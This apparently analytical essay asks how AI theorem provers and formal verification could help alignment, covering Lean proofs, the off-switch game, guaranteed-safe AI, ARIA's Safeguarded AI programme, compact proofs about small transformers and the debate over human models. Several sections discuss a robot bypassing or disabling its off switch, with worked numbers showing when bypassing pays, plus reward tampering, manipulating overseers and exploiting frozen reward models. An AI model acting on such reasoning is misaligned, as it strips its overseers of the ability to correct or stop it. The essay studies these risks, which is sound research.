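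A benchmark of this size would hardly be possible without Lean. Feldman and Karbasi tested one model, GPT-5, on five conjectures in 2025, and they explain that checking the proofs by hand took too long for them to try more. GPT-5 gave nearly correct proofs for three of the problems, one of which refuted the researchers' own conjecture, and failed on the other two. Its false proofs looked plausible, even convincing, until Feldman and Karbasi examined them in detail.

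The study dates from September 2025, so its score is very weak evidence about the models of late 2026. I expect the difficulty of spotting a false proof has changed less.

 Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find, and 722 manuscripts are a lot to read.

### Is alignment waiting for a theorem?

The critic who disputed that an AI could be sandboxed without losing performance also made a more basic objection to mathematical AI, which was that no proposed solution to alignment is held up by an unproven conjecture. If that is right, even an AI that was superb at proving theorems would have little to do.

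The claim seems right about complete solutions, since nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence that needs only a proof to finish it. But theorems can be useful without completing a plan, and Levine lists several precisely stated open problems that bear on safety. One concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to describe a network's internal activity in terms of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Levine asks when this method recovers the true features and when it merges two that often occur together. With an answer, researchers would know when to distrust the method.

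The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, mostly needs something other than proofs. It wants to formalise explanations of what neural networks do, so that researchers can tell when a new input may lead to anomalous behaviour. ARC rejects an algorithm as soon as anyone can tell a plausible story about how the algorithm would eventually fail, and a prover can't do much with such a story until somebody makes it precise. This standard lets ARC rule out many ideas on paper, though ARC admits that it may miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic models.

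In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a conjecture about reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. A random circuit of this kind will almost certainly turn some input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. If a particular circuit never does, that would be a very unlikely coincidence unless something about its structure explains it. ARC conjectured that every circuit that never does this has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the same program would reject every supposed explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits. A refutation would weaken the hope that surprising behaviour always has an explanation that people can find and check. Theorists at the UK's AI Security Institute pose similar problems about debate between AIs, such as under what conditions the honest side can win without far more computing power than the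 dishonest one.

AI has already helped to settle one open problem in alignment theory. Critch, Dennis and Russell asked in 2022 what happens when DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") meets CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, answer the question with a symmetry argument. In their formal system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC's code into CUPOD's, so the two must make opposite choices when they meet. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate, however long the proofs they may search.

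The swap works because Duclaux and colleagues chose axioms that treat the two actions alike. They specified that the actions stand for 0 and 1, but not which is which. The original question did not specify a formal system, and in a system that fixed the order, swapping the words might change the length of a proof. The researchers therefore claim to have settled the problem only for their own system.

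Language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean over about two months. People designed the definitions and theorem statements, and Duclaux and colleagues say they did not use AI to propose hypotheses or set the research direction. A sceptical reader can rely on the kernel to check the proofs and concentrate on the theorem statements, ten new definitions and the logic library they build on. This leaves much less for the reader to check, and achieving it did not require a confined AI.

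The same paper contains a small counterexample to the critic's claim. One of its bots, CupodTrollBot, cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It cooperates with DUPOC only because its search for a proof that DUPOC is CUPOD fails. For DUPOC to cooperate in return, it would have to prove within its own length limit that this search fails. Whether such a proof fits depends on an open question about how long a proof a formal system needs to show that it has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length. So some results in this area of alignment theory do require mathematics that hasn't been proved. However, they concern toy programs that no safety plan depends on.

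Faster proofs also weaken the old objection that too little time is left for this kind of work to matter. Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of the work, came to think this. If an AI can settle a well-posed question in hours, theorists can try many more definitions and discard those with bad consequences. But people still take as long as before to choose the definitions, and a prover is just as helpful to anyone whose mathematics makes AI more capable.

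Hobson's prover, which would also search for the definitions, depends on a stronger assumption. He supposes that problems such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) and value learning (getting it to learn what people want) have simple and nearly unique mathematical solutions. He also expects experts to recognise these solutions within a few days, even if they could not have invented them. On this view, the missing piece is a concept, and the critic was wrong to look for something else.

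The theory of expected utility is an example of what Hobson hopes for. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences, the agent acts as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from its zero point and scale. If somebody found similarly natural conditions for corrigibility, a prover could derive their consequences, and people could check whether they liked them.

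Counting on this would be unwise. Hobson's examples, which also include causal models, are all cases where someone found a neat theory, so they are weak evidence of how often one exists. They also describe reasoning and choice in general, whereas value learning is about what particular people want. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goals and its beliefs from its behaviour, even in principle. Someone who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food or may think the restaurant is closed. We can prove mathematically that this ambiguity exists, but the assumptions needed to resolve it have to come from knowledge of people.

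## From a theorem to a real system

A theorem about an AI system holds only under certain assumptions, which may concern the system itself, the computer it runs on, its surroundings or the people who use it. A prover can work out what follows from these assumptions and may detect a contradiction between them. It can't discover that one of them is false, because a false assumption about the world is usually consistent with the others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware. A proof about a program normally assumes that the memory works, so the proof remains valid even when an attack on the memory makes the system insecure.

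### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI has a reason to let people turn it off. The worry is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being turned off, since a robot meant to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know how much she would value the action. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or press the switch.

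Some illustrative numbers, which are not from the paper, show how the robot should choose. Suppose that the action is worth +10 or −6 to the person, with equal chance, and that she can tell which. Then the options are worth, on average:

acting at once: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2

deferring: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

The robot does better by deferring because the person stops the action whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

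People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person errs at rate e, so that she stops a good action with probability e and allows a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth:

½ × 10 × (1 − e) + ½ × (−6) × e = 5 − 8e

Deferring is worth more than 2 only if her error rate, e, is below 0.375. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 4.2 and the robot should leave the switch alone. If she errs half the time, deferring is worth 1 and the robot should bypass her.

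A prover can do this algebra for every value of e, but it cannot determine which value is right. To measure e, somebody would have to show people proposals whose consequences are already known and count the mistakes. The measured rate might not carry over to real use, because an AI that writes persuasive proposals can change how often people err. On hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed, e could even be above a half.

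Using one error rate is also a simplification. If the person stops good actions with probability x and allows bad ones with probability y, deferring is worth 5 − 5x − 3y. Deferring to someone who approves everything is worth 2, the same as acting at once, while deferring to someone who stops everything is worth 0. In this example, needless caution gives the robot more reason to bypass people than carelessness does.

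The robot's confidence matters as well. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.2 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 9.8e, so the robot does better by ignoring the person if her error rate, e, is above about 3 per cent. Sometimes ignoring the person is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But if the robot is overconfident and the true odds are even, it will bypass a person who errs 10 per cent of the time and get 2 on average instead of the 4.2 it would get by deferring.

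To model imperfect people, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics. This theorem is more general, but applying it to a real system still requires someone to supply those statistics.

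Other assumptions are less visible because they are part of the game's rules. Waiting has no downside, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the game assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the person. Much of alignment research tries to find out whether training produces such a system.

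### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to write such assumptions down. Their group of 17 includes the AI researchers Stuart Russell, who also worked on the off-switch game, and Yoshua Bengio. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts, each of which can be more or less demanding.

| Part | Takes in | Returns | Most demanding version |
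|---|---|---|---|
| World model | An output of the AI and the situation it is in | The effects that may follow, with their uncertainty | No world model at all, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | A description of those effects | Whether they are acceptable | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | The AI system or its output, the world model and the specification | A proof that the AI meets the specification in the model, or a limit on how likely it is to fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

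For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the road, the weather, the rest of the car and how other people behave. The specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. The verifier would try to show that the car obeys the rules in every situation the model allows, or that it breaks them with less than some small probability. If the verifier succeeds, nobody needs to understand the neural network that drives the car.

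Since the world model may not fit every road, Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check its assumptions while the car is driving. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over, with fewer rules and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This is a sensible way to catch false assumptions, but the monitors depend on sensors and can only check what somebody thought to monitor.

Checking a mathematical proof requires no world model. A valid proof is valid in every possible world, so proof checking automatically meets even the most demanding standard for such a model. This is why confining an AI to mathematics looks so straightforward. Once a specification mentions injury, electricity or money, the verifier needs a model of how the AI's outputs affect them.

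People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, since such a model would itself be a generally intelligent AI. They suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours instead and requiring the proof to cover all of them. In the off-switch example, we could assume only that the person errs at most 20 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth at least 3.4. If we allow any error rate up to 100 per cent, deferring could be worth as little as −3, so we can guarantee nothing useful. A wider range is more likely to include the truth but weakens the guarantee, and we need evidence about people to justify a narrow one.

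Dalrymple and colleagues propose a confined AI for the verifier. It would interact only with a formal theorem prover, learn only from mathematics and computer science, and act only by adding to a library of formal facts. They expect it to automate much of the expert labour that makes formal verification expensive today. They think its limited knowledge and actions would give it less scope to seek power.

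Such a system could not supply the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physical laws would not show whether a molecule is poisonous to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws. Researchers have to learn those facts from observation. The specification has a similar problem, since it has to capture what people mean by words such as "harm".

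### Is the world too complicated?

An obvious objection to this approach is that the world is too complicated and chaotic for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to this objection.

They first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. By their formula, if a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is correct, but the guarantee can weaken quickly as n grows. If the error probability is one in a thousand per step, a proof that covers a thousand steps guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance of success. To guarantee 99 per cent over the same number of steps, the model may be wrong only about once in 100,000 steps. Like the error rate in the off-switch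 game, ε has to come from measurement.

Their second reply is that an AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger to humanity, and if it can predict the world well enough to do that, then accurate models of the world must be possible. I find this only partly convincing. An AI may use a model that no person could read or audit. A guarantee also requires more of a model than planning does, because it has to cover every way the system could fail, while a planner only has to find one plan that works.

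Finally, they argue that the objection applies to every safety method. Testing also relies on assumptions, mainly that the system will meet conditions like those in the tests. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, that is good evidence about the next million, but the evidence may weaken if other drivers learn that such cars always give way and start driving more aggressively around them. A world model's assumptions are at least explicit, so people can examine them.

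This last reply is the best of the three. It shows that testing relies on assumptions too, but not that formal methods need fewer. A test on a real road includes potholes, glare and drunk drivers even if nobody thought of them, while a world model includes only what its builders put in or what a learning algorithm picked up from data. In an online discussion of formal methods for alignment, one participant agreed that this mismatch made certificates of real-world alignment largely intractable, but still saw a use for proofs. Researchers could list the assumptions that each alignment method needs, rank the methods by how well grounded those assumptions are, and then try to replace the weakest ones. A prover could help identify which assumptions a proof doesn't need, but people would have to do the ranking.

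### ARIA's programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a version of this approach. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. He argued that testing would be too unreliable for AI systems that can exploit situations beyond human experience. One of his examples was the board game Go, where a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat superhuman programs because they failed to notice when he was about to capture a ring-shaped group of their stones. Their excellent results in ordinary games had not revealed this weakness.

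Dalrymple had a very ambitious hope: he expected that people would eventually be able to build models that covered all the physical and social conditions for human flourishing and that humans could audit. But he conceded that it might be impossible to formally verify a fully general AI. He proposed instead to use general AI to help write precise specifications for ambitious tasks, and then to find solutions that people could certify.

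The resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, originally had three technical areas. The first would create languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would develop AI systems that could use these tools, and the third would apply the results to practical problems. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams received funding for the third area. One planned to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. AI systems that learn from rewards might do this well, but grid operators had not adopted them because the systems lacked safety guarantees.

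ARIA dropped its plan for the second area. In April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals from organisations that could do the machine learning. By November, ARIA had decided against funding specialised AI systems because general frontier models had improved so quickly (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It chose instead to expand the tools for the next generation of general models to use. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann took over as director. The updated plan in *Safeguarded AI* concentrates on the tools and on using them for cybersecurity.

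In August 2026 ARIA rearranged its portfolio and moved all the work under *Mathematics for Safe AI* into a broader area called "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The original area no longer exists separately, but ARIA states alongside *Mathematics for Safe AI* that the remit continues in full and that no active project lost funding. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists £59 million for Safeguarded AI and an open call for cybersecurity proposals. Some of the theoretical projects are closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on a learning theory for AI safety, while others remain active, such as Alessandro Abate's on formally certifying AI agents.

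The change of direction in 2025 probably matters more than the reorganisation. The programme now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical computer systems and the physical equipment they control. Software is a natural place to start because the rules of a programming language already define what a program does, which provides much of the world model. But modelling software is a long way from modelling the conditions for human flourishing. And because ARIA has decided to rely on general models, the AI using its tools will have extensive knowledge of people, unlike the confined prover that Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024.

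### Proofs about trained networks

A verifier can check each output without regard to how the AI works, but a theorem like the one about the off-switch game assumes something about what the AI is trying to do. To replace such an assumption with a proof, researchers have to prove things about the network's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for a very small task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. But each had only one layer and one attention head, the component that selects which parts of the input to use. The dimensions they give imply about 8,300 weights per network. On average, the networks answered correctly on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

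A computer can prove a figure like this by trying every possible input, because there are only about 16.8 million of them. This takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network. Trying every input would be hopeless for longer inputs, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work.

Gross and colleagues found that the networks give much more attention to larger numbers, then copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. They also proved that it is enough to check inputs containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If a network is right on all the simple inputs that can be made this way from a particular input, it is right on that input too. The resulting proof takes about 34 million operations, around four million times fewer than checking every input,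 and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

Shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees. Among the main strategies, the best one using about two million operations guaranteed only 70.2 per cent accuracy. The same kind of proof guaranteed 34.9 per cent without a trick that relies on knowing that some parts of the network's calculation barely vary. The networks' actual accuracy had not changed, so all of the loss came from what the proofs could not account for.

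The loss comes from assuming that everything unexplained is as harmful as possible. When Gross and colleagues replace part of a network with a simpler approximation, the replacement leaves a small error. They don't know how the errors from different parts combine, so they have to assume the worst combination. For one important part of the network, the proven maximum error was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

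The problem should get worse as networks get larger. Suppose there are 10,000 independent errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. They would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 10, but a proof that can't rule out their all having the same sign has to allow for 1,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a funder of the project, also hopes to formalise this approach. Such an estimate might work on much larger networks, but it would not be a proof, and a network trained to hide something may not be typical.

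Even the proof that checks every input depends on an assumption about users. The accuracy of 99.92 per cent is an average that counts every input equally. Gross and colleagues found that the networks copy numbers below about seven less reliably, but this hardly affects the average because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 per cent of inputs. Somebody who used a network only for small numbers would get little reassurance from the theorem. The method also works for other mixtures of inputs, but someone has to know which mixture the users will supply.

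*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of how a network works, since a more faithful explanation should allow a shorter proof or a better guarantee. It cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Grading explanations may be the more realistic use for now. Researchers who explain a network's behaviour often have only their own judgement and a few experiments to show that they are right, and a proof would be a much stricter test.

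Other verification methods already handle larger networks. Dalrymple wrote in 2023 that formal methods could be applied to AI systems with more than 100 million weights. But Gross and colleagues point out that most earlier work of this kind proves a much narrower property called local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input, such as slightly brightening a photograph of a stop sign, won't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover inputs that nobody chose to check.

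Frontier language models are far larger and more complex than the networks in these proofs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, about 21 million times as many as one of Gross and colleagues' networks. It also had many layers and kinds of components that their networks lacked. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of a thousand fragments, compared with 16.8 million possible inputs in the toy task. The toy task can also be specified completely as "return the largest number", but nobody has a complete specification of "don't deceive the user".

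A confined AI is well suited to proving statements about a network that finds the largest of four numbers, because the network's weights are only numbers and statements about them are pure mathematics. A language model's weights also encode much of what the model learned from human writing, including how people think and what persuades them. A prover that understood those weights in detail could learn about people from them, even if its own training data contained only mathematics.

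## Making human concepts precise

Words such as "harm", "consent" and "deceive" are about people. Someone has to define them mathematically before a prover can work with them, and an AI that knows nothing about people may be little help with that. Hubinger makes a stronger claim about STEM AI, a proposal to train a model purely on abstract science and mathematics. He says it is the only one of the 11 proposals for safe advanced AI he reviewed that can't do alignment work.

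He argues that STEM AI is safe because it doesn't model or think about humans at all, but that alignment work requires thinking about humans, since the point is to align AI with them. Giving alignment work to a STEM AI therefore removes the reason for trusting it. The model might do the work well, but its users would have no special reason to believe the results.

Hubinger worries that STEM AI would produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build, without making that AI any more likely to be aligned. He mentions that one possible remedy is to use the system to develop technology that might help alignment indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer), but he finds it quite unclear whether this would work.

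Both premises are stronger than they need to be. A detailed picture of how people behave would make a model good at deceiving them, but a symbol that stands for a person doesn't provide one. The off-switch game, for example, represents a person only as a value for the robot's action and an error rate. A system could prove every theorem about this person without learning basic facts about people, such as that they have hands. The second premise treats alignment work as a single task, but some alignment problems may require no more detail about people than this game includes.

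In a discussion published in 2021, someone asked Garrabrant, a critic of human models, whether an AI kept away from human models should be allowed to think about decision theory. He said that thinking about agents in general was already scary, though less so than thinking about humans. An AI that understands agents might attack whoever is running it, even without knowing what they are. If developers exclude agents as well as humans, a STEM AI can't work on FairBot or the off switch either, and Hubinger's conclusion is close to right after all.

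### People as variables

If developers allow a system to reason about abstract agents, it could work on corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists "safely interruptible agents" among the existing safety work that doesn't rely on human models. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced this idea in 2016 with the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or, for more reward, carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, the operator switches the robot off and brings it in. The robot may learn from this that outdoor work earns little reward and stay inside even on dry days, which the operator doesn't want.

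Orseau and Armstrong's definition requires, roughly, that interruptions don't change what the robot eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. They showed that Q-learning, a standard learning method, meets this requirement. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, whatever the robot was forced to do next. The operator appears in the mathematics only as a rule that sometimes overrides the robot's choice, so the proof would be the same if a faulty cable caused the interruptions.

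Reward tampering, in which an AI interferes with the source of its reward instead of doing its task, also has an abstract version, and proving results about it requires no knowledge of people. Suppose a robot earns a point for each box it sorts. It could sort 50 boxes in an hour, or it could edit the counter to read 1,000. If it tries to maximise the counter's future reading, it will edit the counter, but if it judges its plans by the present rule, editing is worth nothing because it sorts no boxes.

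The problem changes when the reward is a person's rating, because tampering then means influencing that rating improperly. An AI that explains its work clearly also influences the rating, so someone has to specify which kinds of influence are improper.

Side effects lead to the same difficulty, even though they look like a matter of physics. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room by a short route, which breaks a vase, or 8 points for a longer route, which crushes a dry leaf. To discourage side effects, the designer subtracts 3 points for every irreversible change. The short route is now worth 7 and the long one 5, so the robot breaks the vase. If the penalty applied only to breaking the vase, the long route would be worth 8 and the robot would take it. Nothing in physics makes the vase matter more than the leaf. Researchers have proposed subtler measures, such as how much an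 action reduces the robot's ability to achieve a range of other goals, but somebody still has to choose the goals. Kumar and Garrabrant add that such measures make most sense for agents that act directly in the real world, and those agents will probably have to model humans anyway.

Manipulation is much harder to treat abstractly. If we define it as sending a message that changes what the listener does, then a weather forecast counts as manipulation. Restricting the definition to false messages excludes the forecast, but it also excludes a salesman's pitch that mentions only the true facts that favour a sale. Defining it as sending a message that the listener would object to if she understood its purpose is closer, but that definition depends on what people object to.

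Consent and harm are also hard to define formally. If consent means signing a form, the definition wrongly includes a patient who can't read the form. Requiring that the patient understand the form still wrongly includes someone who signs because she fears losing her doctor if she refuses. Defining harm as injury would count a surgeon's incision, which is usually not a harm. People notice these errors because they already know how to use the words.

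If the arguments in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) are right, even a complete record of somebody's choices would not replace a definition of harm. The paper argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content of human values". Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. The paper also argues that a utility function neglects the possibility that some values can't be compared on a single scale.

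Corrigibility belongs partly to each group. A mathematician can define what it means for an AI to disable its off switch. But an AI that talks its operator out of pressing the switch may be giving good advice or manipulating her, and the theory of interruptible agents provides no way to tell which. Hubinger is therefore right about some alignment problems but not all, and those he is right about include much of what people fear from a clever AI.

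### The dispute over human models

Kumar and Garrabrant, who wanted more research on AI without human models, acknowledged that it isn't obvious how to put such a system to good use. Even if it solved theorem proving or learned to manufacture things atom by atom, giving people access to it would not obviously lead to a future that reflects their values, which the system doesn't contain. People, or other systems that don't model people, would have to convert useful tasks into precise ones that make no reference to humans.

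Explicit specifications of human concepts are fragile because they usually leave out something people care about. Researchers therefore increasingly give vaguer instructions and leave the machine to interpret them, but Kumar and Garrabrant couldn't see how to automate this without a model of humans. Tasks also contain information about the people who set them, most obviously when the task is something like designing a transit system for human passengers. Finally, modelling humans may be the best way to perform well. Developers may want an AI to reproduce some human ways of thinking, and these may be hard to separate from human preferences.

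In his debate with DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, published in 2021, Garrabrant gave a new main reason for avoiding human models. He thought that after 20 years of serious effort, people might be able to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of telling whether it is modelling its overseers to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all thoughts about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative ones. This is also the best defence of Hubinger's strict wording, since "in any way" is a clearer line than "in too much detail".

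Shah replied that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task. An AI for physics needs little information about them, while one for sales or marketing needs a lot, whoever provides the feedback in training. He conceded that the kind of feedback matters too. If people judge how an AI reasons, and not just its results, the AI learns more about the people judging it. He guessed that this might increase a physics system's information about humans tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. It would make hardly any difference for a marketing system.

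Shah still wanted people to give this feedback. Without it, an AI would have to develop its reasoning by a process like evolution, and that reasoning could be alien and hard to inspect. He also thought STEM AI would become less safe as it became more capable. An AI somewhat smarter than humans might never think about them, but an immensely capable one that sought more resources would have a reason to study the outside world and would discover people there.

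Shah preferred an approach called iterated amplification, which trains an AI to imitate a person who answers questions with the help of earlier versions of the AI. He considered it over a hundred times more likely to work than a plan without human models. Garrabrant gave his own approach a small but non-negligible chance of being enough to "save the world", and he wanted people to study it because its risks were different in kind and few researchers were looking at them. Both men thought their real disagreement was about oversight, which Shah was much more optimistic about.

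Developers have since taken Shah's approach and trained their strongest systems on human writing, though this doesn't show which approach is safer. Shah's point about tasks seems right, and it counts against using a confined AI to define human concepts. An AI that proves theorems needs feedback only on its results, and a proof checker can supply it. No program can check whether a proposed definition of consent is correct, so people have to give the feedback, which by Shah's standard makes the task more like marketing than physics.

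Someone else could still give a confined AI a human concept in mathematical form. A person could write the definition, another model could learn it from human data, or the definition could refer to what a mathematically described person would decide.

### A person writes the definition

Writing the definition by hand is the most effective way to limit what the AI knows, because the AI sees only a formula. People are involved before the AI starts work, when they choose the definition, and again whenever they revise it.

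A prover can help revise definitions. If manipulation is defined as any message that changes what the listener does, and a useful message as one that leads her to a better choice than she would otherwise have made, the prover could quickly derive that every useful message is manipulation. It would have no basis for rejecting this result, but a person would see at once that the definition is useless and try another. Mathematicians similarly revise a new definition when it turns out to include unwanted objects.

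An AI that sees people reject twenty definitions of harm and keep the twenty-first can also learn something about what they care about. It probably can't learn much from twenty formulas, and developers could reset it after each attempt so that it doesn't see the whole sequence.

The bigger weakness is that people have to notice what is wrong with a definition. A prover can derive consequences for years without reaching one that would make someone object, particularly if the definition leaves out a consideration entirely. For example, if a formula for harm covers only physical injury, the prover won't derive any theorems about humiliation from it.

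### A model learns the concept

People can label examples of a concept and train a model to predict their labels, instead of writing a definition. Hubinger describes a version called narrow reward modelling. People judge an AI's behaviour on one kind of task, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI learns to get a high reward. A detector stops the AI when it meets a situation too different from those in training. People can also inspect the AI and the reward model with transparency tools.

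Once the reward model is good enough, developers can fix its weights. The model is then a mathematical function that takes a description and returns a score, so a prover could in principle use "the score is above 0.9" as part of a theorem. People label examples during training, but they have no further input once the weights are fixed.

But freezing the model doesn't remove what it has learned about people. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a very accurate predictor of whether people will approve of a described outcome, and this method produces such a predictor. So a confined AI that can query the frozen model has access to a human model, even if its own starting knowledge is limited.

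The AI may also exploit the frozen model's mistakes. Suppose a proposal's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The best-scoring of a thousand random proposals will on average score about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 2.3 above the mean. The rest is error. This is still a good proposal, but if large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, a long enough search mostly finds proposals that score well because of error. A stronger AI searches longer and more cleverly, and people who have stopped labelling examples can't correct the score.

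Concepts also have to be applied to new cases. Someone who labelled examples of consent before software could copy voices may have accepted a recorded "yes" as good evidence. A model trained on those labels and then frozen would keep giving such recordings a high score, even though anyone can now fake them. Hubinger's detector might stop the AI if it recognised the recordings as unfamiliar, but good fakes look familiar. Fixing this requires people to label new examples, which temporarily ends the AI's confinement.

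### A described person decides

Nobody has to write down or label what is good if the definition can refer to someone who would work it out. *Indirect normativity*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version. The utility of a possible world w is

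U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

and the AI should take whichever action gives the highest expected U. This is not yet mathematics, because neither "I" nor "reflection" has a formal definition.

Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) proposes a way to define a utility function, U, precisely. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarises it, people first make a mathematical model of one human brain. They then specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. U is whatever utility function the brain settles on. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling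 AI.

U is well defined even though no computer could simulate the centuries of thought needed to find out what it is. The number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is also well defined, although nobody could count them, and we can still be sure that it is larger than a million. Similarly, Christiano argued, we can be confident that the imagined person would not approve of torturing people. If we can predict that, an AI that reasons at least as well as we do can predict it too.

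Many objections concern the choices that go into the model. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, so perhaps the simulated person should never be hungry. But being able to suffer from hunger is part of what makes people sympathise with others, so perhaps she should sometimes be hungry. Whoever builds the model has to make this choice, which is a moral one even though it looks technical. The same is true of choosing how long she thinks and whose brain is modelled. A small mistake could matter a great deal, because an AI that maximises a slightly wrong utility function may produce a world very unlike the intended one.

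Readers of the original post raised other problems. The person has to be clever enough for the process to work, and nobody knows how clever that is. An AI might seize enormous amounts of computing power to make its answer more exact. The person might also go slowly mad in her strange environment. One critic argued that this last possibility rules out using the process as a definition of human values, because if we can describe ways the process might go wrong, we must mean something else by "values". This is a strong objection to calling the result correct by definition, though a process that is usually right could still be useful.

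Christiano himself later wrote that it was unclear whether an AI able to acquire power could also reason about such an abstract definition. He was also concerned that the imagined people would be very unlike real ones. In a newer version, the AI would predict what people would say in futures that it might bring about. This is easier to predict, but Christiano acknowledged that these people might prefer to keep quiet if the AI made a serious mistake early on, because if they admitted it, the AI would choose a different future and they would never exist.

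Christopher King's *Inference from a Mathematical Description of an Existing Alignment Research* adapts the 2012 proposal to alignment research, so the imagined person solves a research problem instead of saying what is good. King defines corrigibility as the solution that one particular alignment researcher would find if she had unlimited computing power, all the time she needed, and extreme caution. The AI then predicts the plan that an aligned superintelligence she built would propose.

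Modelling a brain is difficult, so King proposes to identify the researcher physically. The team sequences her DNA and defines her as the largest clump of particles within some distance of matching DNA. It also stores a copy of the internet in DNA, to distinguish our world from other possible ones. To fix the date, it encodes a random message in a strand of DNA, keeps only a cryptographic hash (a short code from which nobody can recover the message), and throws the rest into the volcano Kīlauea. Without the message, nobody can recreate the scene later. The mathematical definition covers every arrangement of particles that contains all three kinds of DNA, and places the researcher from such an arrangement in a simulated laboratory.

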